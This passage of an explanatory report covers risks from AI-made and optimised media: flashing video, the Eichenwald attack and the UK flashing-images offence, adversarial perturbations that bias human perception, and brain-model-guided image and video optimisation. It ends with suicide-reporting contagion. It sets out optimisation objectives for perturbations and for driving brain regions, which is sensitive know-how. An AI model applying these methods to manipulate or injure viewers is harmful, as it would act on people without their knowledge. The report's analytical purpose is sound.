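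*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests still-image generators in ten risk domains, from chemical hazards to forged documents. It assesses what a picture could help someone do, so it doesn't cover pictures that are themselves dangerous to look at, and striped patterns aren't among its domains.

These benchmarks therefore don't show whether any generator checks for flashing. A developer who wanted to add a check would best apply it to the finished output, because a harmless request for a thunderstorm or a concert might produce a video that flashes. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which both the consumer app and the developer interface pass through input and output moderation. A flash check added to the output moderation would cover both. It would also take much less computation than the AI models that Cao and colleagues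 used as moderators, since it needs only arithmetic on the pixels.

Even so, a check inside video generators would miss some AI-made videos. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a method that spread in autumn 2026, in which a language model writes a program that draws every frame, without a video generator. One of its authors used to need five days to make a five-minute science video and now makes three to five in a day. A check at upload or on the viewer's device would cover these videos too.

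No seizure caused by an AI-generated video appears to have been documented. This is only weak reassurance, because a doctor treating such a seizure would have reason to record that the video flashed but might never learn that it was AI-generated.

### The attack on Kurt Eichenwald

Some people send flashing images to cause seizures. The best-known victim is Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had spoken publicly about his epilepsy. In December 2016 a Twitter user sent him a flashing animated image with a message that he deserved a seizure, and he had one.

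In March 2017 federal agents arrested John Rivello of Maryland on a charge of cyberstalking. Prosecutors said he had written to others that he hoped the image would cause a seizure. A Texas grand jury then indicted him for aggravated assault with a deadly weapon, and named the tweet and the animated image as part of the weapon.

Eichenwald also sued Rivello for battery, a civil wrong that normally requires physical contact. In *Eichenwald v. Rivello* (2018), the federal court in Maryland refused to dismiss the claim. It accepted that light from a screen could make the necessary contact, and that a new way of injuring someone's body could still be battery. At that stage the judge had to assume that Eichenwald's account was true, so the ruling did not decide whether Rivello was liable.

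Treating light as physical contact needs a limit, because a printed insult also reaches its reader as light. The ruling suits cases where the light itself causes the injury, and would be hard to extend to harm caused by the content's meaning.

Federal prosecutors later dropped their charge and left the criminal case to Texas. In December 2019, Eichenwald's lawyer announced that Rivello would plead guilty there. The 2018 ruling is the better guide to how courts treat such images, because an announced plea is not a conviction.

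### Section 183, "Zach's law"

In Britain, the campaign for a specific offence began in 2020. Zach Eagling, an eight-year-old with epilepsy and cerebral palsy, was raising money for the Epilepsy Society with a sponsored walk when people flooded the charity's Twitter profile with flashing images. Zach was unharmed, but several others who followed the fundraiser reported seizures, according to the government's statement *Cyberflashing, epilepsy-trolling and fake news to put online abusers behind bars*. The charity's chief executive, Clare Pelham, said laws written in the age of typewriters could not reach the attackers.

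Epilepsy Society's *#ZachsLaw* describes the campaign's progress through Parliament. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended an offence in July 2021, two parliamentary committees backed it, and the government agreed in December 2022. The offence became section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) and came into force on 31 January 2024. The charity believes it is the first law in the world written specifically to protect people with epilepsy.

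A person commits the offence by sending flashing images electronically, without a reasonable excuse, in either of two situations. In the first, the sender could reasonably foresee that someone with epilepsy would be among the viewers and intends such a person to suffer harm. This covers an attack on a charity's followers, where the sender has no particular victim in mind. In the second, the sender intends to harm a particular person whom they know or suspect to have epilepsy, and believes that person will or might see the images. A separate offence covers someone who shows the images on a phone to a person they know or suspect to have epilepsy.

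"Harm" means a seizure, or alarm or distress. This definition goes further than the Law Commission's recommendation, which concerned only an intention to cause a seizure. The prosecution has to prove that the sender intended harm, but not that anyone suffered it, so the offence would apply even if the target looked away. It covers links and forwarded messages, and applies whether the image plays automatically or the viewer has to press play.

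The Act defines flashing images by their risk of causing a seizure in a viewer with photosensitive epilepsy, not by the ITU's numbers. A court can therefore consider an image that passes a checker but is still dangerous, though it may need expert evidence.

Healthcare professionals acting in that role cannot commit either offence, which protects doctors who use flashing lights for diagnosis. Antoniou (2024), in *New communications offences enacted by the Online Safety Act 2023*, lists recognised news publishers, broadcasters and public cinema screenings as exempt too. Internet services do not count as senders of what their users post. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The law also applies to people who act abroad if they normally live in England, Wales or Northern Ireland.

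Because section 183 requires intent, someone who carelessly posts a flashing video, whether filmed or AI-generated, commits no offence under it even if a viewer has a seizure. Broadcasters have to guard against such accidents, but section 183 does not place that duty on ordinary uploaders or platforms.

No prosecution under section 183 appears to have been reported, though courts have sentenced people for other offences in the same Act. Antoniou records a 66-week sentence for cyberflashing in March 2024, less than two months after the offences took effect, and Olliers Solicitors' *A Legal First Under the Online Safety Act* reports that the first person charged with encouraging serious self-harm under section 184 was sentenced in July 2025. The lack of reported prosecutions under section 183 might mean that the new law deters attackers, or that police struggle to identify them and prove their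 intent. Figures for complaints to the police would help to distinguish these explanations.

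## Images altered by neural networks to change what people see

A program can measure the brightness and flash rate that make an image dangerous to photosensitive viewers. Adversarial perturbations, which are changes computed to mislead neural networks, would be harder to detect. They often look like faint noise, and several experiments have found that they also influence people.

An altered image might "sway" people by causing a statistical bias, a changed percept, or an injury to the viewer. With a bias, people choosing between two answers pick the one the alteration was computed to favor slightly more often than chance, without seeing anything different. With a changed percept, they see a different object. Evidence of a bias does not show that people saw a different object, and neither finding shows that the image injured them.

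### Computing a perturbation

An image classifier is a network that turns the numbers in a picture into a probability for each category it knows. A slight change to one pixel slightly changes those probabilities, and calculus gives the direction of the effect for every pixel at once. A program can therefore start from a photograph X and search for an altered version X′ that solves this problem:

maximise log P(target category | X′), subject to |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

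The bound ε (epsilon) keeps the altered picture close to the original by limiting how much each pixel value can change. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. With ε = 2, a value of 130 has to stay between 128 and 132. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used a standard search that repeatedly moves every value a small step toward the intended network output, then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. Each change is tiny, but a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 values, and the effects of the changes on the network add up.

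The search needs access to the network's internal workings, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. But a perturbation computed for one network often fools others, even if they have a different design or learned from different pictures. This is probably because the perturbation contains faint features that occur with the target category in real photographs, and that many networks have learned to use. Searching against several networks at once favours these shared features over the quirks of any one network. The resulting picture is therefore more likely to fool a network that wasn't used in the search, and it might also fool a person.

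### Very brief viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. The researchers computed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, and gave the networks a first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They limited the perturbations to ε = 32, which was large enough for people to notice the change on the screen. Participants saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

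Any noise makes a briefly seen picture harder to recognise, so the control was the same perturbation turned upside down. Flipping it keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more errors with the aligned version. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes. Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed the data and put the average increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

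In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted category more often than chance, which noise alone cannot explain.

This effect is a bias in forced choices made under conditions designed to cause errors. With unlimited time, people generally saw the original object. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They accept that the aligned perturbation may sometimes hide a detail that helps people identify the animal, so this could account for part of the 2018 effect.

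The paper also includes an altered picture of a cat that looks like a dog even when viewed for a long time. Elsayed and colleagues did not use this picture in the experiment, and they made it from a picture of a cat that already looked rather like a dog.

### Do people and machines agree?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead tested whether people could tell how networks had misclassified pictures. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw each pattern with the network's label and a random alternative, and guessed which label the network had given. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, and 98% of them did better than chance. In a later experiment, people chose a label for each pattern from a list of 48, and 90%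 of them matched the network more often than chance.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that the share of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often people agree with the machine. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches to count as agreeing. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. Mean agreement in the two experiments with 48 labels was about 10%, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched the network on at least half of the patterns.

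They also suspected that people were guessing from colour and shape. A network had labelled one pattern with a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. "Volcano" is a good guess when the other options are three random labels, but a much weaker one when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a glowing orange curve. On ten such patterns, people agreed with the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were competing labels, where chance was 25%. A further experiment used patterns that had fooled at least nine of ten networks, and agreement with the networks' labels fell slightly below chance when the alternatives were competing labels.

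Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated this objection. In one experiment they used the network's second-ranked label as the alternative, and people still preferred its top label 62% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network gives its top label more than 99% confidence, its second-ranked label may not be the alternative that people would find most tempting.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. When people see the label options, they can often work out why a machine chose one, but they may not see what the label describes. What they see matters more for a possible hazard, and the reply is convincing on that point. The reply doesn't settle whether a subtle change to an ordinary photograph can affect people, since most of the disputed pictures were neither subtle nor photographs.

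### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues designed their main experiments to address that gap. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Because both versions came from one photograph, its obvious content could not favour either. The bound ranged from ε = 2 to ε = 16, and each of three experiments had almost 400 participants.

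The strictest experiment, with 389 people, matches the cat test in the talk by Sohl-Dickstein, who is a co-author. People saw two copies of a picture, for example of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. Someone who always picked the more distorted copy would have given the same answer to both questions.

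Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the predicted picture about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At ε = 2 they chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used in the search chose it 85.3% of the time. These rates would result if the perturbation decided 4 of every 100 choices for people and about 71 for the network, with a coin toss deciding the rest.

This design answers much of the objection from Dujmović and colleagues, because it reports the average size of the effect and doesn't depend on a convenient set of wrong labels. But it again establishes a bias rather than a change in what people see. When people had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even at ε = 16, so an altered picture of an omelette still looked like an omelette to them.

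The effect doesn't seem to require a network built like a brain. Perturbations worked whether they came from convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual cortex, or from self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of a picture directly and aren't modeled on biology in this way. In a head-to-head test, 396 participants preferred the pictures from the self-attention networks, whose perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both people and networks are sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images.

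### Networks trained to resist perturbation

Researchers produced much larger effects by changing the network that guides the search. Adversarial training makes a network "robust" by training it on perturbed pictures with their correct labels until small perturbations no longer cause it to mislabel them. A search against a robust network has to find changes that look more like real features of the target, and these changes are the most likely to affect people.

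In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. With perturbations from a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. For photographs collected from the internet and social media, the figure was 55%. The disruption changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing did not explain it.

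This is the strongest evidence that the alterations changed what people saw. Every picture had the same nine answer options, all animals, so a favorable choice of alternatives can hardly explain why people picked the intended one so often.

The changes were also larger, although Gaziv and colleagues call them small. They limited the total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values) to 30. By the same measure, two typical photographs differ by about 130. A change of 30, spread evenly, would shift each pixel value by about 20 of the 255 levels, ten times the smallest limit in the unlimited-viewing experiments. Random noise of the same total size doesn't impair people's recognition, so the pattern of the change matters as well as its size.

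It is also unclear whether people were fooled, because if a program paints faint feathers and a beak onto a dog, "bird" may be a fair description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues had raised this problem about their own images, and answered that people with enough time still saw the original object. That answer doesn't apply to perturbations that work at 800 milliseconds. Participants reported only which animal they saw, not whether the picture looked altered, and a visible alteration would be much less worrying than a hidden one.

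The same technique can help people see correctly. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used robust networks to exaggerate the features of a picture's true category. Beginners learned to recognise moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue, starting with easy, enhanced pictures and moving gradually to harder, more natural ones. On unaltered test pictures, they beat chance by a margin 33 to 72% larger than a control group's. The benefit therefore carried over to unaltered pictures, though the training also selected easier pictures and told people the right answer after each attempt.

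### How far a robust network matches human vision

If robust networks categorized images as people do, a program could predict any image's effect on a viewer. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 1,008 generated images that two robust networks confidently put in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories, with ten people judging each image.

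Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, from 48.6 to 51.3%. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks in each comparison always gave opposite answers and people had to side with one of them. Individual networks could still have scored higher or lower, but none did much better than the others. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 85 to 87% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous.

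Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the images give a fairer measure of general agreement. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

This is consistent with the 60% result, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to real photographs and gives no direct guidance on where the boundaries between categories should lie elsewhere. A robust network can therefore be sensitive to some of the same changes as people and still have its boundaries in different places. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, found a similar mismatch with generated pictures that change gradually from duck to rabbit. Eight classifiers and a group of people switched from one answer to the other at different points.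 Researchers can use a network to find images that might change what people see, but they still have to test those images on people.

### Images tailored to one person

People also differ in how they see ambiguous images, and a program can learn some of these differences. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that lay on the boundary between two readings for neural networks, such as 3 and 7. They collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people, after excluding 154 others who failed attention checks. People also disagreed about many of the digits. When the researchers adjusted a network to each person's answers, it predicted that person's choices about 5% better than a network adjusted to the whole group.

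They next tried to make pairs of people read the same image differently. Eighteen volunteers each judged about 500 digits, and the program used their answers to build a network for each person. It then generated new digits for pairs of volunteers, aiming for one person to read a 3, for instance, and the other a 7. The pairs chose the two intended digits, in either order, about 3 percentage points more often than with the first set. When they did, the share of cases in which each person read the digit meant for them rose by about 12%.

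These results show a shift in individual judgements, not that an image overturned a clear perception, because the digits were ambiguous from the start. Still, tailoring added to the effect after only a few hundred answers per person, and a service that records people's choices for years would have far more data.

A companion study, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used faces instead of digits. It generated 1,678 faces, each meant to fall between two emotions such as anger and fear, and collected 22,450 judgements from 66 people. For nearly 80% of the faces, at least 60% of the answers named one of the two intended emotions. Like the digit study, it provides evidence about how people judge ambiguous pictures. The results show which emotion people recognised in a generated face, not what they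 felt.

### Harm

Elsayed and colleagues warn that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person look less trustworthy before an election. Veerabadran and colleagues add that a weak effect on each viewer could still be reliable across a population, and that a program could produce such images automatically and on a very large scale. But they tested whether pictures looked more like cats or trucks, and leave open whether a perturbation can change an impression such as trust.

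A bias of two percentage points would also be hard to exploit outside the laboratory. It appeared when people compared two almost identical pictures and had no other reason to prefer either. A voter looking at a politician can also consider party, policies and past conduct. Even if the manipulation worked, it would persuade voters unfairly rather than injure them.

Changing what someone sees in an image could do more damage if they acted on what they saw. For example, a doctor might misread an altered scan, but this would harm the patient rather than the doctor who viewed it.

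The researchers reported no injuries to viewers in these experiments. They searched for image changes that would affect category labels, not cause discomfort or seizures, and they recorded choices, confidence and response times, not symptoms. Their samples were also too small to rule out a rare reaction. The three main unlimited-viewing experiments had 1,174 participants in total, and a group of that size would probably include no one with a susceptibility that affects 1 person in 4,000, the upper estimate for visually provoked seizures.

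## Images and videos optimised against models of the brain

The perturbations that nudged people towards "cat" were optimised against image classifiers. Researchers can target the brain more directly with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads. A program can search for a stimulus that the model predicts will excite a chosen part of the brain, and researchers can then test it on people. These experiments are the best available evidence on whether AI could compute an image that injures ordinary people.

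### Building an encoding model and running it in reverse

Many encoding models of the human brain rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and oxygen as an indirect sign of activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, started with existing scans of people watching film clips. They ran the clips through Inception V3, a network already trained to classify photographs, and recorded the activity in its layers as a list of about 78,000 numbers per frame. For every voxel, they then fitted a list of weights so that the weighted sum of these numbers came as close as possible to the scanner's measurements:

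Sᵥ(x) = wᵥ · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers for image x, wᵥ is the list of weights for voxel v, and Sᵥ(x) is the voxel's predicted response. They used a pretrained network because there are too few scans to train one from scratch. They fitted the weights with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so makes the model less likely to fit noise in the scans.

To run the model in reverse, they held the weights fixed and changed the image. For a region r with n voxels, the search looked for the image x that would

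maximise Sᵣ(x) = (1/n) Σ Sᵥ(x), summed over every voxel v in the region

The search started from random noise and took 2,500 steps. It resembled the search for an adversarial perturbation, except that it targeted a brain region instead of a category and the image did not have to stay close to an existing photograph.

### Searching with a model or with a living brain

Closed-loop optimisation uses measured responses instead of predicted ones. A program shows stimuli to a person or animal, records the responses, and uses them to choose the next stimuli. *From Seeing to Remembering* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such system, MindPilot, which improves images using feedback from EEG recordings. Errors in a model of the brain cannot misdirect this kind of search, but the person or animal has to keep viewing stimuli while it runs.

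The time needed to measure the brain's response at every step of a search is a serious obstacle. In the monkey experiments of Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, a search typically took 5,000 steps. Measuring the response to one picture reliably took eight seconds, because the researchers showed it about 40 times at five pictures a second. Measuring every step this way would have taken over 11 hours for a single picture. With a model of the brain, the researchers altered 50 photographs for each of several goals overnight.

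Gaziv and colleagues call their two-day method closed-loop because they used recordings from the first day to shape the pictures for the second. But they searched for those pictures using the model, and did not feed the monkeys' responses to the finished pictures back into the search.

### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

The researchers recorded from three macaques with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. On the first day, a monkey saw at least 10,000 photographs while the electrodes recorded activity at about ten sites, each typically picking up several neurons. They used these recordings to fit a model, f, that predicted the activity of all the sites from a picture.

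Their aim was to shift this activity in a chosen pattern with few side effects. The pattern might be more activity at one site, or at several sites together. If a program adds a change δ to a photograph x, the predicted shift in activity is Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x). With u for the chosen direction of the shift, the search in effect solved this problem:

maximise Δ · u, while keeping the part of Δ that points in other directions within a small budget b

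The researchers measured the monkeys' actual responses the next day. They reported the results in σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs. A site's whole normal range spans about 4σ. Activity shifted by an average of 2.7σ in the intended direction, about 2.6 times the unintended shift. In one experiment, a site that fired 54 to 294 times a second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered versions.

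The effect also held when the experiment imitated natural viewing, in which the eyes jump around a scene. The monkeys saw sequences of eight cropped views, each for about 180 milliseconds, and the shift was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ in the standard set-up. The researchers describe the alterations as nearly imperceptible, based on their own visual impression. They did not test what the monkeys perceived or whether the monkeys' behaviour changed.

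### Regions of the human brain

Shinkle and Lescroart showed their computed images to people in a scanner, so their results include measured brain responses. The images for a face-selective region contained parts of faces, and those for a scene-selective region looked like scenes. They tested five regions in each of two people. In four of the five, images computed for that region evoked a stronger average response than images computed for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person, but only in the face region for the other person.

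They then computed images from the averaged models of four people and showed them to four others. The images had a statistically significant effect in three of the five regions, including those for faces and bodies, but the tests did not measure how large the effect was. The control was also much coarser than in the monkeys, because each region contains a vast number of neurons and the experiment measured only their combined effect on blood flow.

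### Evolved videos

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two-second videos. Its program searches for a text prompt p, rather than adjusting pixels, to maximise Sᵣ(G(p)), where G(p) is the video a generator makes from the prompt and Sᵣ is again the average predicted response of region r.

Each prompt is a list of attributes such as subject, lighting and camera motion. The program scores 20 prompts, keeps the best 30%, and mixes and randomly changes their attributes to produce the next set. It first uses 400 evaluations to find a good still image, then 200 to find the best way to make it move.

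The videos evolved for the face region contained faces, those for the place region contained scenes, and those for the motion regions contained coherent motion. Playing a video instead of showing its first frame as a still raised the predicted response of the motion region MT by 0.61 and of the face region by 0.14, in the model's arbitrary units. Nobody watched the videos in a scanner to test these predictions. The same model guided the search and scored the results, so the search could have exploited errors in the model without anyone noticing.

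### TRIBE v2

In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a much broader encoding model (Meta AI, *Introducing TRIBE v2*). It passes video, sound and text through three existing AI models, and a further network combines their output to predict fMRI activity across the brain (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*).

Press accounts, including The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, say Meta trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. According to the paper's breakdown of the data, the training set contained about 452 hours from 25 people. The other 695 people were in the datasets used for testing.

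In the best of those datasets, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median individual, whose scan is noisy. The model can therefore predict the typical response better than one person's scan can. But a correlation of 0.4 explains only about 16% of the variation in the group's response, and predictions for regions deep in the brain were two to three times weaker than for the cortex.

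Dang and colleagues used TRIBE v2 to make videos more memorable. They fitted a formula that uses the activity TRIBE v2 predicts in 200 cortical regions to estimate how well people will remember a video. On 297 videos not used in the fitting, its estimates correlated with human memorability scores at 0.637. A language model then rewrote each video prompt 20 times, guided by predicted memorability and how well the video still matched the original request.

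In this study, the researchers only predicted brain activity, but they did measure memory. Thirty viewers watched a stream of videos and pressed a key when they recognised one. They recognised 85.0% of the brain-guided videos, compared with 77.1% of videos from Seedance-2.5, a commercial generator prompted to make memorable videos.

This is evidence that the whole system works, but it doesn't show how much the brain model contributed, because the two sets came from different generators. In another test, the researchers removed parts of the brain feedback and memorability fell, but they measured it with their own formula instead of with viewers. The successful techniques were also familiar from film-making, such as close-ups and sudden motion.

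### The marketers and the replay test

Marketers quickly saw a use for TRIBE v2. The Keyword, a marketing newsletter, suggested that a brand could compare two advertisements by their predicted brain responses before showing either to customers. The app *Ad Brain Scorer* gives advertisements seven "brain scores", including one for emotional engagement. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a "Digital Twin" of the Brain* describes social media posts promising that the model could reveal whether an audience would ignore a video within 0.3 seconds.

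That last promise can't be right, because the released model gives one prediction per second of a blood-flow signal that takes about five seconds to peak. The model's licence is another obstacle. A copy of the model card posted by XALCHEMIST lists the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, which TUN says allows free use for academic and nonprofit research, with a separate arrangement for commercial applications.

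*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) tested the more general claim that predicted brain activity reveals what holds people's attention. The paper describes its model as the original TRIBE, which won a 2025 competition for predicting brain activity. But Sahu and Pandey downloaded the weights of TRIBE v2, so the result applies directly to the marketers' tool.

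They ran the model on the first minute of 48 popular YouTube videos and calculated the overall strength of the predicted response across the cortex for each second. They compared this curve with YouTube's graph of the moments viewers replay most. Viewers often replay openings regardless of content, so the researchers first removed the effect of a moment's position in the video. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, which was indistinguishable from zero and no better than the 0.040 for loudness alone. The data largely rule out a correlation above 0.14.

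Restricting the analysis to particular brain networks did not help. A program trained to forecast replays from the predicted brain activity reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did a program that used no brain data and predicted the average replay curve of the other videos. Without this control, anyone testing a "brain score" could easily mistake a similar result for success.

Measured brain activity has predicted behaviour better. *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes a study in which activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, predicted how well advertisements boosted sales. Sahu and Pandey point out that the cortical surface they analysed leaves this region out. Their result is therefore not evidence that brain activity is useless for predicting behaviour, and replaying a moment also differs from buying a product. The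 memorability result also suggests that TRIBE v2's output can help when researchers fit it to human judgements and compare whole videos, but it doesn't support a score that nobody has checked against what viewers do.

### Could AI compute an image that injures an ordinary viewer?

The argument for such an image has four premises:

1. Brains are physical systems, and some inputs make them fail.
2. Optimisation can find those inputs.
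3. Models of the brain are good enough to search with.
4. The effect carries over to other people and to normal viewing.

Each premise is true in a modest form. The conclusion needs much stronger versions, for which there is little evidence.

Seizures in photosensitive people prove that an image can make a brain fail, but they don't show that every brain has such an input. A physical system that is easy to damage in some ways may be very hard to damage through one particular channel. A screen delivers only a limited amount of light, and most brains can contain the activity that starts a seizure in a susceptible person.

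One argument for the premise is that susceptibility is a matter of degree, since many people who never have seizures still find flicker and stripes uncomfortable. This makes it plausible that a computed image could be very unpleasant for ordinary viewers. It doesn't establish that an image could injure them, and discomfort gives most people a reason to look away.

**What optimisation finds.** The searches in these studies selected for brain activity or memorability, not injury. When researchers maximised the predicted response of the face region, the resulting images showed faces. Strong activity isn't damage in itself, as the example of drifting stripes shows.

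Some patterns of activity may also be impossible to produce through the eyes. When Gaziv and colleagues allowed no predicted side effects, their search found no alteration that worked. Some targets were much easier to reach than others. Tang and colleagues tried a search on videos that followed the model's gradients, but it did worse than chance selection would have. The predicted responses to its videos were 24% of those to natural clips.

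Optimising a video can cause harm that nobody asked for. Dang and colleagues found that sudden motion was associated with higher predicted memorability. A system that rewarded sudden changes without limit might produce flashes, although their study reports none. This is a good reason to run a flash checker on optimised videos, but flashes are a known hazard to susceptible people rather than a new hazard to everyone.

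TRIBE v2 lacks information that a search for a harmful image would probably need. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) applied the standard tests that neuroscientists use to map the senses. In a real brain, the left side of the visual cortex responds to the right side of the visual field, and vice versa. TRIBE v2's predictions did not show this pattern, probably because the model averages video features over the whole picture. The predictions also lacked the orderly map of sound frequencies found in the auditory cortex.

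The model did locate the response to motion correctly. Of the 1% of cortical points that responded most selectively to motion, 22% lay in the brain's main motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex. Strawa concludes that the model is suitable for experiments on what is in a picture, but not on where it is. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) also finds the strongest agreement with real scans in visual regions, and advises researchers to interpret such comparisons qualitatively.

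A more basic problem is that a seizure requires nerve cells to fire together, and fMRI cannot follow activity from one millisecond to the next. A model trained only on fMRI therefore predicts how active a region will be, but not whether its cells will fire in a dangerous rhythm. D'Ascoli and colleagues add that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't yet cover clinical conditions, so it does not represent susceptible viewers.

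A search for harmful images needs accurate predictions of how the brain will respond, not explanations. It therefore matters little here whether the neuroscientist Karl Friston is right, in IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, that large AI models can't advance our understanding of the brain because to understand is to explain. Stanislaw Wozniak of IBM Research makes a more relevant point in the same article, that AI models cope much less well than brains with unforeseen circumstances. An image that injured ordinary viewers would presumably be unlike anything in the training data, and a model's predictions are least reliable for such images.

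The monkey experiments are the strongest counterevidence, because their model found images that drove neurons well beyond their normal range. But the model predicted larger and cleaner effects than the researchers measured, and it covered about ten recording sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons. More data should improve such models, and TRIBE v2's accuracy was still rising with more training data. But more data would not restore the position information that TRIBE v2 averages out or the fast timing that fMRI misses, so a better model would also need a different design and different recordings.

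Shinkle and Lescroart's images worked on people whose scans had not been used to make them, but this success depended on a face-responsive region that most brains share. The finer control in monkeys came from a model fitted to each animal's own neurons, using thousands of recorded responses. An attacker would not have those recordings for a stranger.

Gaziv and colleagues also used their model to look for a single alteration that would work on any photograph, but the model predicted that it would have no net effect, so each picture needed its own alteration. This makes it harder to affect people under ordinary conditions, because a viewer's eyes keep moving and each movement puts a different picture at the centre of vision. In their imitation of natural viewing, the researchers avoided this problem by choosing the eight views and their order themselves.

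They suggest that augmented-reality glasses could alter what a person sees quickly enough to keep up with eye movements, and they have beneficial uses in mind. Eye movements would then no longer protect the wearer. But the glasses would have to compute the right alteration in the fraction of a second before the eyes moved again, whereas the computer in the monkey experiments could run overnight.

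## Ideas said to harm those who hear them: suicide reporting and Roko's basilisk

Some content is said to harm people through its meaning, whereas an image computed to injure ordinary viewers would have to work through their senses. News reports of suicide are the best-measured example of harm through meaning, because researchers can count deaths before and after them. Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI, became famous as an idea said to endanger anyone who hears it, but nobody appears to have measured its effects.

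### The Werther effect

The Werther effect is the rise in suicides after a publicised suicide, which Bostrom cites as a role model hazard. It is named after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero takes his own life. After the novel was published, there were reports that young men in Europe had imitated him.

A single death can't establish the effect, because nobody knows whether that person would have died anyway. Researchers therefore look for more deaths than expected across a whole population. In an interrupted time series, they use the period before the news to estimate how deaths vary with the season and the long-term trend, then compare the prediction with what happened afterwards. A simple version of the model is:

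log(expected deaths on day t) = trend + season + β · Xₜ

Xₜ is 1 in the days after the report and 0 at other times. The rate ratio, e^β, is the death rate after the report divided by the rate expected without it. If a country would normally have 1,000 suicides in four weeks, a rate ratio of 1.13 means 130 more.

In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) applied a model of this kind to daily deaths in South Korea from 2005 to 2018. Suicides rose by an average of 16.4% within a day of reports that a celebrity had died by suicide. People also reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own gender. Both findings favour imitation over a background cause such as a recession, which would be unlikely to raise deaths overnight or to follow the celebrity's gender.

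In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled the existing research. They found 31 suitable studies, none with a low risk of bias, and based their main estimates on the 20 with a moderate risk.

| What the media reported | Deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
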